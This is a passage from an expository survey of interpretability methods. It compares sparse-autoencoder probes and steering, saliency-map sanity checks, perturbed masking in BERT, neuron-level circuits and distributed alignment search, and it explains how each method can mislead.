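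An SAE's approximation loses some of the information in the activation, so we would expect SAE probes to win only where a short list of meaningful entries prevents overfitting. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or flipping up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes didn't help in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training ones, for instance in language, ordinary linear probes usually generalized better.

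*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a similar result on a safety task. The team, which had invested heavily in SAEs, trained probes to detect whether a user intended harm, then tested them on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. Linear probes on the activations did better than probes on SAE entries. The team suspected that its SAEs had seen too little chat data, but fine-tuning them on chats only narrowed the gap.

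SAE probes helped the team find misleading patterns in its training data. Removing those patterns helped the linear probes too, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues had used simpler methods to find similar problems. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority, citing other negative results as well as its own.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied that these experiments don't test whether SAEs break activations down correctly. Even a perfect dictionary might not give probes that generalize better, because better generalization also requires the task to depend on a few of the network's own concepts. A team member answered that the size of the gap still suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Another possibility, raised in the post, is that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the linear probe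 combines many related ones. Training on labels makes this easy for the linear probe, but it isn't possible with only a few dictionary entries.

The objection seems right about the dictionary, but the results still count against using SAEs as classifiers when labels are available. Marks sees more promise where nobody has labels for the thing that needs changing. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues used SAE entries to remove a classifier's reliance on gender without any data that isolated gender. But deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this makes the result weaker evidence for the method, but doesn't accept that it refutes the general argument.

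Both sides of the exchange compared SAEs to clustering, which groups data in ways that can suggest ideas without being uniquely correct. This is a much weaker claim than that an SAE finds the network's true features, and it is easier to reconcile with the results of the random controls. It also means that SAEs have to outperform other ways of generating hypotheses, such as examining single neurons, which requires no dictionary, or reading the model's outputs.

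### Steering, and a partial rebuttal

Classification mainly tests the encoder, while steering tests the decoder. To steer with entry $f$, a researcher sets its score to a chosen value $\alpha$ and leaves the other scores and the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. The result is simply

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f,$$

so everything depends on whether $d_f$ is a direction that the model uses for the concept.

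*AxBench* (2025) compared SAE steering with other ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets zero on any of them scores zero overall. SAEs did worse than a set of simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than any other method.

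In a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark used poor labels for the SAE entries. Those labels came from a public database of descriptions written by language models. They instead matched entries to topics using user-tagged posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums. An entry matched "baseball" well if it was active often enough in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They also filtered entries by a measure of their effect on the model's output and chose a separate steering strength for each one.

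With these changes, SAE steering on several forums performed about as well as *AxBench* had reported for LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning with a small number of added weights, but still worse than prompting. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so entries that matched a topic in the data generally also steered the model toward it. This is some of the better evidence that SAE directions match their labels, because the researchers derived the labels from activity and then tested them by intervention.

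The comparison with LoRA is less reliable. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because their labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The original benchmark also used one rule to set the strength for all entries, while the new study tuned it for each entry.

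Their method still learns the dictionary from activations alone, but it uses human tags to choose which of the 131,000 entries count and what they mean, so the SAE is no longer a purely unsupervised fit. A good control would run the same search on an SAE with a frozen random decoder. The trained encoder could still supply entries that match the tags, but adding their random directions to an activation shouldn't bring up the topic. If it did, the search rather than the dictionary would explain the method's success.

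## Saliency maps, masked words and single neurons, which need no training

A method with nothing to train can't memorize labels or learn a dictionary that optimizes a training loss better than it describes the network. But its output can still show structure that the network lacks, because that structure may come from the input.

### Saliency maps that survive random weights

A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind is the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the network's score for "bird" on image $x$, the map is $\partial S/\partial x$, which gives each pixel the change in the score if that pixel became slightly brighter. Other maps modify the gradient:

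- gradient × input multiplies each entry by the pixel's own value;
- integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies it by the difference between the two images;
- GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer;
- guided backpropagation sets negative entries to zero whenever the gradient passes back through a ReLU.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back toward the input. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random.

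In maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization, and the absolute values still correlated with those of the original maps. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so the maps no longer showed which pixels counted for or against the answer.

The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, although the labels were unrelated to the digits.

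Methods that multiply the gradient by the input give a map in the shape of the digit even when the gradient is random. This happens because the background pixels in these images are black and have the value zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is.

Convolution can have a similar effect without any multiplication by the input. Suppose each unit of a one-layer network looks at a pixel and its two neighbors, multiplies them by −2, 1 and 0.5 from left to right, adds the results and applies a ReLU. The network's output is the sum of all its units. This is part of a longer row of pixels with one edge in it:

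| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit before the ReLU | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a flat region, these units are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. It can vary only around the edge, and it does for many random sets of weights, but not all. Three positive weights, for instance, would make every unit active and leave no pattern. Adebayo and colleagues found that several saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no model. They also cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues suggesting that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input.

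*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result depends on the images. If an image contains a single object, a map outlining it may be correct for the trained network, but an edge detector would outline it too. The paper uses images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network had to name, and their maps looked different from those of a random network.

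Guided backpropagation responds to the weights on some tasks, but someone who has only ordinary photographs still can't tell whether a map reflects the model or the picture. Passing the test is also weak evidence, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong. Nobody knows what the correct maps are, as the 2021 paper acknowledges.

### Masking words two at a time

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, looked for grammar in BERT without training a probe. BERT learned language by guessing words hidden behind a mask, so masked sentences are familiar input. To measure how much word $x_j$ affects the guess at word $x_i$, they masked $x_i$ and recorded BERT's activation at that position. Then they masked $x_j$ as well and recorded it again. The impact is the distance between the two activations:

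$$f(x_i,x_j) = \big\|H(x\setminus\{x_i\})_i - H(x\setminus\{x_i,x_j\})_i\big\|$$

Doing this for every pair of words gives an impact matrix. With invented numbers, the matrix for "dogs chase cats" might look like this:

| Word to guess | "dogs" also masked | "chase" also masked | "cats" also masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | – | 3 | 1 |
| chase | 2 | – | 5 |
| cats | 1 | 6 | – |

To find phrases, an algorithm splits the sentence where words in the same part affect each other most and words in different parts affect each other least. If it splits "dogs chase cats" after "dogs", the average impact is 5.5 within "chase cats" and 1.75 across the split. If it splits after "chase", the average is 2.5 within "dogs chase" and 3.25 across the split. The first split is better, and it correctly makes "chase cats" a phrase.

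Wu and colleagues show a real matrix for a sentence about politicians' social media accounts changing hands. In "this will be a little different", masking "different" strongly affects the guesses at the words before it, all of which depend on "different" in the hand-annotated tree. In "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", "media" and "on" are both next to "transitions", but the impact between "media" and "transitions" is much larger than the impact between "transitions" and "on". This fits the grammar, since "media transitions" is the closer unit.

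They then built whole trees from the matrices and compared them with annotated trees. The right-leaning baseline makes each word depend on the next one or, for phrases, repeatedly splits off the first word. They scored dependencies by the percentage correct and phrases by F1, which combines the share of true phrases a method finds with the share of its phrases that are true.

| Method | Dependencies, short sentences | Dependencies, 1,000 varied sentences | Phrases, short sentences | Phrases, standard test set |
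|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed masking | 58.6 | 41.7 | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| Right-leaning baseline | 49.5 | 35.0 | 56.7 | 39.8 |
| Left-leaning baseline | 20.6 | 10.7 | 19.6 | 9.0 |
| Perturbed masking on a random BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 | – | – |

The large lead over a random BERT shows that the trees depend on something BERT learned. The right-leaning baseline is a harder test, since it ignores the words and still easily beats the random BERT. The lead over this baseline is small, and on the varied sentences this lead also depends on the settings. Wu and colleagues tried three combinations of distance measure and tree-building algorithm, and the other two scored 34.1 and 33.2, below the baseline.

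The algorithm for finding phrases had a built-in preference for right-leaning trees. Removing this preference lowers the score on the standard test set by 0.9 points and leaves a lead of 1.4. The paper highlights subordinate clauses, where perturbed masking finds 51.9%, about 3.4 times as many as a language model designed to learn phrase structure, but the right-leaning baseline finds 68.8%.

Perturbed masking does better on dependencies if the direction of each link is ignored, scoring 52.1 on the varied sentences against the baseline's 39.9. In "on Sunday", for example, it makes "Sunday" depend on "on", while the annotators chose the reverse, and linguists have used both conventions. Perturbed masking can't learn the annotators' convention from labels, as a probe would, so its score understates how much structure it finds. The researchers did give both it and the baselines the main word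 of each sentence, taken from the human annotation.

The method can miss a link when two words supply the same clue. In "these two dogs bark", "these" and "two" both signal a plural noun, so masking either one may barely change BERT's prediction of "dogs", even if BERT uses both. A low value in the impact matrix therefore doesn't show that BERT treats two words as unrelated. A high value can come from meaning instead of grammar, as between "salt" and "pepper", so it is better evidence that BERT relates two words than that the relation is grammatical.

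### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP. Each MLP computes a long list of neuron activations $a_k$, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector $w_k$ to the residual stream in proportion to its activation:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_k a_k w_k$$

Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated things, which was a main reason for training SAEs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons with SAEs were wrong to use the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are no more likely to be individually meaningful than those of the residual stream. By contrast, the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each activation $a_k$ separately, so rotating the activations would change the result. This encourages the network's features to line up with individual neurons.

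They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to score every component's importance and 40 to test the result. They kept the highest-scoring components as the circuit $C$, replaced the others with their average activations, and measured the gap $m$ between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs:

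$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component averaged. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's preference. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else, which should make the same ratio zero.

Using neuron activations instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller, but they were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. At that point the researchers were scoring importance with integrated gradients, the method used for saliency maps. They then switched to RelP, which multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair by a modified gradient:

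$$\mathrm{RelP}_v = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

RelP uses a gradient that treats parts of the nonlinear steps as constants, much as the R-lens does. It needs one backward pass, whereas the integrated gradients runs used ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, which closed the remaining gap with the SAEs.

Because the researchers ran the final tests on the original model, an error in RelP's approximation could lead them to pick worse neurons but couldn't make a bad circuit look good. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error that an SAE adds. But agreement in four fixed patterns is a narrow task, and a circuit of 200 neurons may be harder to understand than one of 200 SAE entries.

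### Where the trained labels come in

Arora and colleagues also repeated Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas experiment, using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. RelP picked out 257 neurons for the prompt. From these the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then adjusted the strength of one group at a time, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name capitals of other states.

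The neurons are part of the network, but trained models produced their descriptions. For each neuron, a language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and a second model, fine-tuned to simulate neurons, selected the one that best predicted the neuron's activity. The claim that a particular group represents Texas depends on these descriptions, at least until someone tests it by steering, but the claim that 200 neurons control agreement does not. People also chose which 23 of the 257 neurons to show and picked the steering strength for each group from a range.

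These descriptions can miss what a neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from the same model and set of descriptions. One neuron adds the token "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description doesn't mention John, because it covers only the texts that activate the neuron. Shone and Dunlap found this role by reading the neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens.

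Judged by its inputs alone, this neuron seems to have two unrelated functions, but it has the same effect on the model in both cases. Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns, which is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's result if unrelated inputs often call for the same output, as with this neuron. *NeuronScope* uses language-model agents to describe the patterns separately, and its descriptions track activity better than those from methods that make a single attempt.

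### Are most neurons already legible?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, makes a much broader case for neurons in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped produce the early evidence for superposition in image models and now thinks he misread it. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share.

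Cammarata attributes most of the untidiness in InceptionV1's late layers to its architecture. He made changes that help deep layers learn, kept the model size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but he did not find that they combined unrelated things.

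A neuron can do one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "neuron pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

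The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and regards the later uses as offshoots of one job. Someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop might count two. Cammarata says the estimate shifts with the threshold for weak activations and the definition of "one thing", and should be used only as a rough guide. As with SAE entries, it would also help to know how often the same procedure finds one main job for a random direction.

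*Media Monitor* reports mixed reactions in the MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

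*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, provided some of the missing measurements in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those MLPs raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

They also tested whether descriptions written by AI agents predict what a neuron does. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, token by token. This undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that the test could restore. The descriptions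 therefore capture much of what matters about a neuron when it is strongly active, but less about its weak activity.

A pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the sparsity result on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stop its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other model families that don't use mixture-of-experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

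The result for Qwen3.6 also looks weaker when more of its neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left alone one MLP that processes every token. According to inneratom-ai's calculation, including that MLP's neurons means the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough.

These counts suggest how Cammarata and Hilton could both be largely right. They are consistent with the claim that individual neurons are legible, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. But even with an accurate description of every neuron, an auditor would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce one token. Arora and colleagues avoid this by explaining only a single choice between two verb forms, but even their 200-neuron circuits are hard to read. The researchers list the number of neurons in a circuit as a limitation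 and call for better ways to group them.

### Comparing methods by what they can change

Interventions can be used to compare trained and untrained methods, because each method can produce a direction to push. Bhalla and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2024 on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. They tried to make the models mention ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, in response to 210 open-ended prompts such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished".

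An SAE already has a decoder that turns edited scores back into an activation. For the logit lens, the researchers used a pseudoinverse of the unembedding matrix, $W_U^{+}$. They raised the score for a topic's token above all the others and converted the edited scores $z'$ back:

$$\hat h' = W_U^{+}z'$$

The tuned lens works the same way but includes its trained correction. For edits of similar size, the logit lens generally got the topic into the text most often, ahead of SAEs and probes. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned accidental correlations in their training data and that many SAE entries had the wrong labels. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than any of these methods and harmed the text's coherence less.

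The test suits the logit lens unusually well. The lens takes its direction for "coffee" from the same matrix that the model uses to score "coffee" as the next token, so pushing along that direction can produce the word directly, whether or not the model was representing the concept. The lens's success shows that it controls words well, but is weaker evidence that it reads intermediate layers correctly. We also can't infer from it how the lens would do on a topic that no single word expresses.

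*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) made a similar comparison with neurons. A neuron's output vector steered models about as well as directions from trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap trained nothing new, but a Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons, using automated descriptions and Jacobian-lens readings as well as the passages that activated them most. The comparison therefore shows how well neurons can work without labels for the task, but not how well they could work without any trained model to help find the right ones.

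## Maps fitted between a network and an algorithm

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. DAS trains an alignment map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables until changing an activation affects the output as changing the corresponding variable would. An intervention is a strong test of a direction that researchers found by other means, such as a probe or a neuron's output vector, but in DAS the intervention is also the training target.

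### Swapping one variable between two inputs

DAS is based on the theory of causal abstraction. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect on the output as a matching change to the network's activations. Giving the same answers as the algorithm isn't enough, because different algorithms can reach the same answers by different steps.

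The method has five steps:

1. Propose an algorithm and name its intermediate variables.
2. Pick two inputs, a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if one variable had its value from the source.
3. Run the network on both inputs, rotate their activations at one layer, copy a few of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base, undo the rotation and let the network finish.
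4. Train the rotation, leaving the network's weights alone, until the network's answers match the algorithm's.
5. Count how often they match on pairs of inputs that played no part in the training.

The result of the last step is the interchange-intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, and the rows of $R$ are the trained directions for the variable, the swap is

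$$h' = h_b + R^\top(Rh_s - Rh_b).$$

Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum \log p(y^{*}\mid h'),$$

where $y^{*}$ is the algorithm's answer after the swap and $p$ is the probability that the network gives it.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on a task with two pairs of items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for it first checks each pair, then compares the two results. Here is a swap of the variable for the first pair:

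| Input | First pair | Second pair | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A | B C | Yes | No | No |
| Source | D E | F F | No | Yes | No |
| Base after the swap | A A | B C | No (from the source) | No | Yes |

The network answers "no" to both inputs, so a "yes" after the swap can't come from copying the source's answer.

To see why the rotation matters, let $a$ be 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and let $b$ do the same for the second pair. Suppose a layer stores the two numbers $\big(\tfrac{a+b}{2}, \tfrac{a-b}{2}\big)$, and later layers answer "yes" when the second number is zero. The base activation is then $(0,1)$ and the source activation is $(0,-1)$. Copying the first number changes nothing, and copying the second gives $(0,-1)$, which still means "no". But along the direction halfway between the two axes, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$,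 the swap gives

$$(0,1) - (1,1) = (-1,0),$$

and the answer becomes "yes". Neither coordinate holds the variable by itself, but a rotation can find it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated this experiment on small networks with three layers of 16 units. Swap accuracy fell substantially in the third layer when the map was a rotation, as Geiger and colleagues had also found, but a more flexible, nonlinear map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every layer. An auditor who tried only rotations might conclude that the network computes the two variables early and no longer keeps them separate later.

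### When the intervention is the training target

Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, and the moves it then predicted were independent evidence because the probe had not been trained on them.

DAS lacks this independence. Its loss rewards any map that makes the swaps work, so high swap accuracy is a training result, like a probe's accuracy on its labels. The more other algorithms the same map could have matched, the less that accuracy proves. Testing on new pairs rules out a map that has memorized the training pairs, but not one that computes part of the algorithm itself, as the nonlinear probe on Othello-GPT probably did when it computed each disc's color.

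### Any network can match any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved how far this can go. Their theorem covers maps that are invertible, so that the swapped activation can go back into the network, but otherwise unrestricted. It states that such a map can match a network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts are, because each is a finite string of tokens.
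- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove this for transformers with random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues later extended the result to trained ones.
- At every layer, some activation makes each possible answer the clear winner. This can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but such failures seem to be rare in practice.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one spare coordinate in each layer.
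- The network already solves the task.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, the activations they produce are too. The map can therefore assign each activation a unique number and write that number into every new coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the input, and so determines the value of every variable.

If the base has serial number 17 and the source has 42, then after a swap one coordinate is 42 and the rest are 17. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map can be defined to turn it back into any unused activation. The mixture identifies both inputs, which together determine the algorithm's answer, and the map returns an activation for which the network gives that answer. An unused one is always available because there are only countably many mixtures but uncountably many activations for each answer.

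In this construction, the map performs all of the algorithm's computation. The network only needs a different activation for each input and at least one activation that leads to each answer. A perfect match with an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence about how the network solves the task.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from data, and Sutter and colleagues found a case where they couldn't learn one. Their proposed algorithm for the two-pair task copies the first item and does everything else in a single step. Even with a nonlinear map, swap accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance. The map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but not the full set of 1.28 million, probably because the map was too small.

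### Perfect scores on random language models

Sutter and colleagues tested language models on indirect-object identification, the task of completing text such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to" with the right name, here "Anna". Their proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Replacing its value in this example with the value from a source sentence that repeats its first name should change the answer to "Ben". Only the two names count as answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

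Their nonlinear map was a reversible neural network, which transforms an activation through several layers and can be run backward exactly. They trained it with two passes over a million swaps in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. On models with random weights, swap accuracy reached 100% at every size, although these models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last assumption and had no algorithm to find. The map could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models during training, though less accurately once they were fully trained, and these models never learn the task.

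The researchers' conclusions about the largest model would have depended on the map's flexibility. The model started to learn the task around training step 3,000, but swap accuracy with an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. With a linear map, swap accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

A low score can also be misleading. On the smallest random model, the map's training loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly dropped. Someone who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that no alignment existed. The researchers also tried five versions of the largest model, trained from different random starts. Even the nonlinear map failed on one version that had learned the task, and they attribute this failure to poor training of the map.

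In these experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on the random model. On the trained model, it still worked perfectly, and a linear map worked reasonably well. The map for the random model had apparently relied on the names in its training data, much as a part-of-speech probe can memorize a tag for each word.

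### The subspace illusion

A rotation can't assign serial numbers, so restricting DAS to rotations rules out the theorem's construction. But in 2023 Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda pointed out that a trained rotation can still produce what they called an interpretability illusion. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the illusion as a combination of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The disconnected direction separates the inputs, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The dormant direction doesn't vary between the inputs, but it would change the output if activated.

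Suppose the base activation is $(-1,0)$, the source activation is $(1,0)$, and later layers read only the second number. The first number is then disconnected and the second dormant. Training can choose the direction halfway between them, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the swap gives

$$(-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1).$$

The second number is now 1, although it was 0 for both inputs, and the output changes. The network ignores the difference between the inputs, but the changed output makes it look as if the network had used it.

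In this example, copying the whole source activation would expose the illusion without any training. It has no effect on the output, because the second number stays at 0. If swapping one direction has an effect that swapping the whole activation doesn't, the network probably doesn't pass on the information through that direction.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, again including Geiger, replied that a swap isn't wrong just because part of it lies in a direction that later layers ignore. Suppose instead that a network stores a variable as either $(-1,-1)$ or $(1,1)$, and later layers still read only the second number. The right direction to swap is again the one halfway between the axes, although its first component has no effect.

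The reply is correct about such cases, so an ignored component doesn't prove that a direction is an illusion. But the two examples differ in whether ordinary inputs ever change the number that later layers read. If ordinary inputs never change it, the swap puts the network in a state that those inputs never produce, and the effect, though real, is poor evidence of how the network handles them.

### Parasite features

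*Parasite Features* describes a broader version of the problem. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, and a steering direction changes the output. Neither needs to be dormant, and the network may use both for unrelated purposes. A parasite feature is an alignment that connects them, so the property appears to control the output.

The paper illustrates this with a language model that produces grammatical English. Researchers add one neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no connections to anything later in the network, so the model behaves exactly as before. But an alignment map can combine the neuron with the direction that makes verbs singular or plural. Copying the value along this combined direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can then change "is" to "are", as if the subject's gender determined whether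 the verb was singular or plural.

Linear maps are especially prone to this, because they can read one direction and write along another. If $\Phi$ is an invertible matrix, swapping the first coordinate of $\Phi h$ gives

$$h' = h_b + \big(r^\top(h_s - h_b)\big)\,w,$$

where $r$ is the first row of $\Phi$ and $w$ is the first column of $\Phi^{-1}$. The only constraint on the two is that $r^\top w = 1$. Let an activation's first number be gender, as above, and its second be −1 for a singular verb and 1 for a plural one. The man is then $(-1,-1)$ and the woman is $(1,-1)$. With $r = (1,0)$ and $w = (1,1)$, swapping from the woman to the man gives

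$$(-1,-1) + 2\,(1,1) = (1,1),$$

which is plural. The map has read the difference in gender and written it into the number of the verb.

A rotation must read and write along the same direction. Along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the swap gives only $(0,0)$, which is on the border between singular and plural. If the network represented gender more strongly, as −3 and 3, the same rotation would give $(0,2)$, and the verb would be plural. The paper's two theorems differ mainly in the conditions they require. A linear map can always connect the directions if the activations fall into tight, well-separated groups. A rotation can do so only under stricter conditions, chiefly that the gap along the discriminative direction be large compared with the values along the steering direction.

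Both theorems also require the network's outputs to match the algorithm's before any intervention, a condition the paper doesn't list. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, whatever the map, so if the algorithm gives women plural verbs and the model doesn't, their outputs differ even on this swap. Comparing the algorithm with the model's ordinary output is therefore enough to reject the gender feature, but not a parasite feature whose algorithm gives the right answers.

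### A false carry in Llama 3.1 8B

Addition is such a case. When we add 27 and 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so we carry 1 into the tens column. Adding 18 and 11 requires no carry. If a model stores a "carry" variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. An interpretability benchmark proposed this algorithm for Llama 3.1 8B, but rotations could not align it with the model.

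The researchers used a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activation and then applies a linear transformation to just two of the new coordinates. With this map, the swaps worked at layer 20. The researchers then ran three tests of whether the map had located a real carry variable.

The first was to move activations to points across the plane of those two coordinates and record how the answer changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal of the plane, but moving an activation along that diagonal had no effect. The answer changed only along the other diagonal. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B. There, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form.

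The second test removed the plane from the activations. Llama's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12%, give or take 0.13 points. The plane may contribute a little, but the model is almost as accurate without it. As with any removal, a redundant pathway may have hidden part of the effect.

In the last and most convincing test, the researchers trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by an amount from 1 to 9, although a real carry can only change it by 10. Each of these maps worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition would add 3 whenever there is a carry, so the map's success with 10 isn't evidence of a carry variable either. The model might still have one, perhaps in a nonlinear form.

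Plain rotations are not always safe either. The researchers trained both kinds of map to make gender control verb number in GPT-2 Medium. The rotation multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 13 at its best layer, and the more flexible map did no better. In Qwen2 1.5B, the rotation multiplied the odds by about 8 and the flexible map by about 17.

A parasite feature connects two causally independent directions, but the paper acknowledges that it has no general definition of independence within a network, which is a weak point in its argument. It treats directions as independent if they concern unrelated properties of language, or if moving along one doesn't affect what the other does. The first criterion is easy to apply to gender and verb number, but less helpful when an auditor doesn't know which properties a model has learned to connect.

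### Which restrictions and controls help

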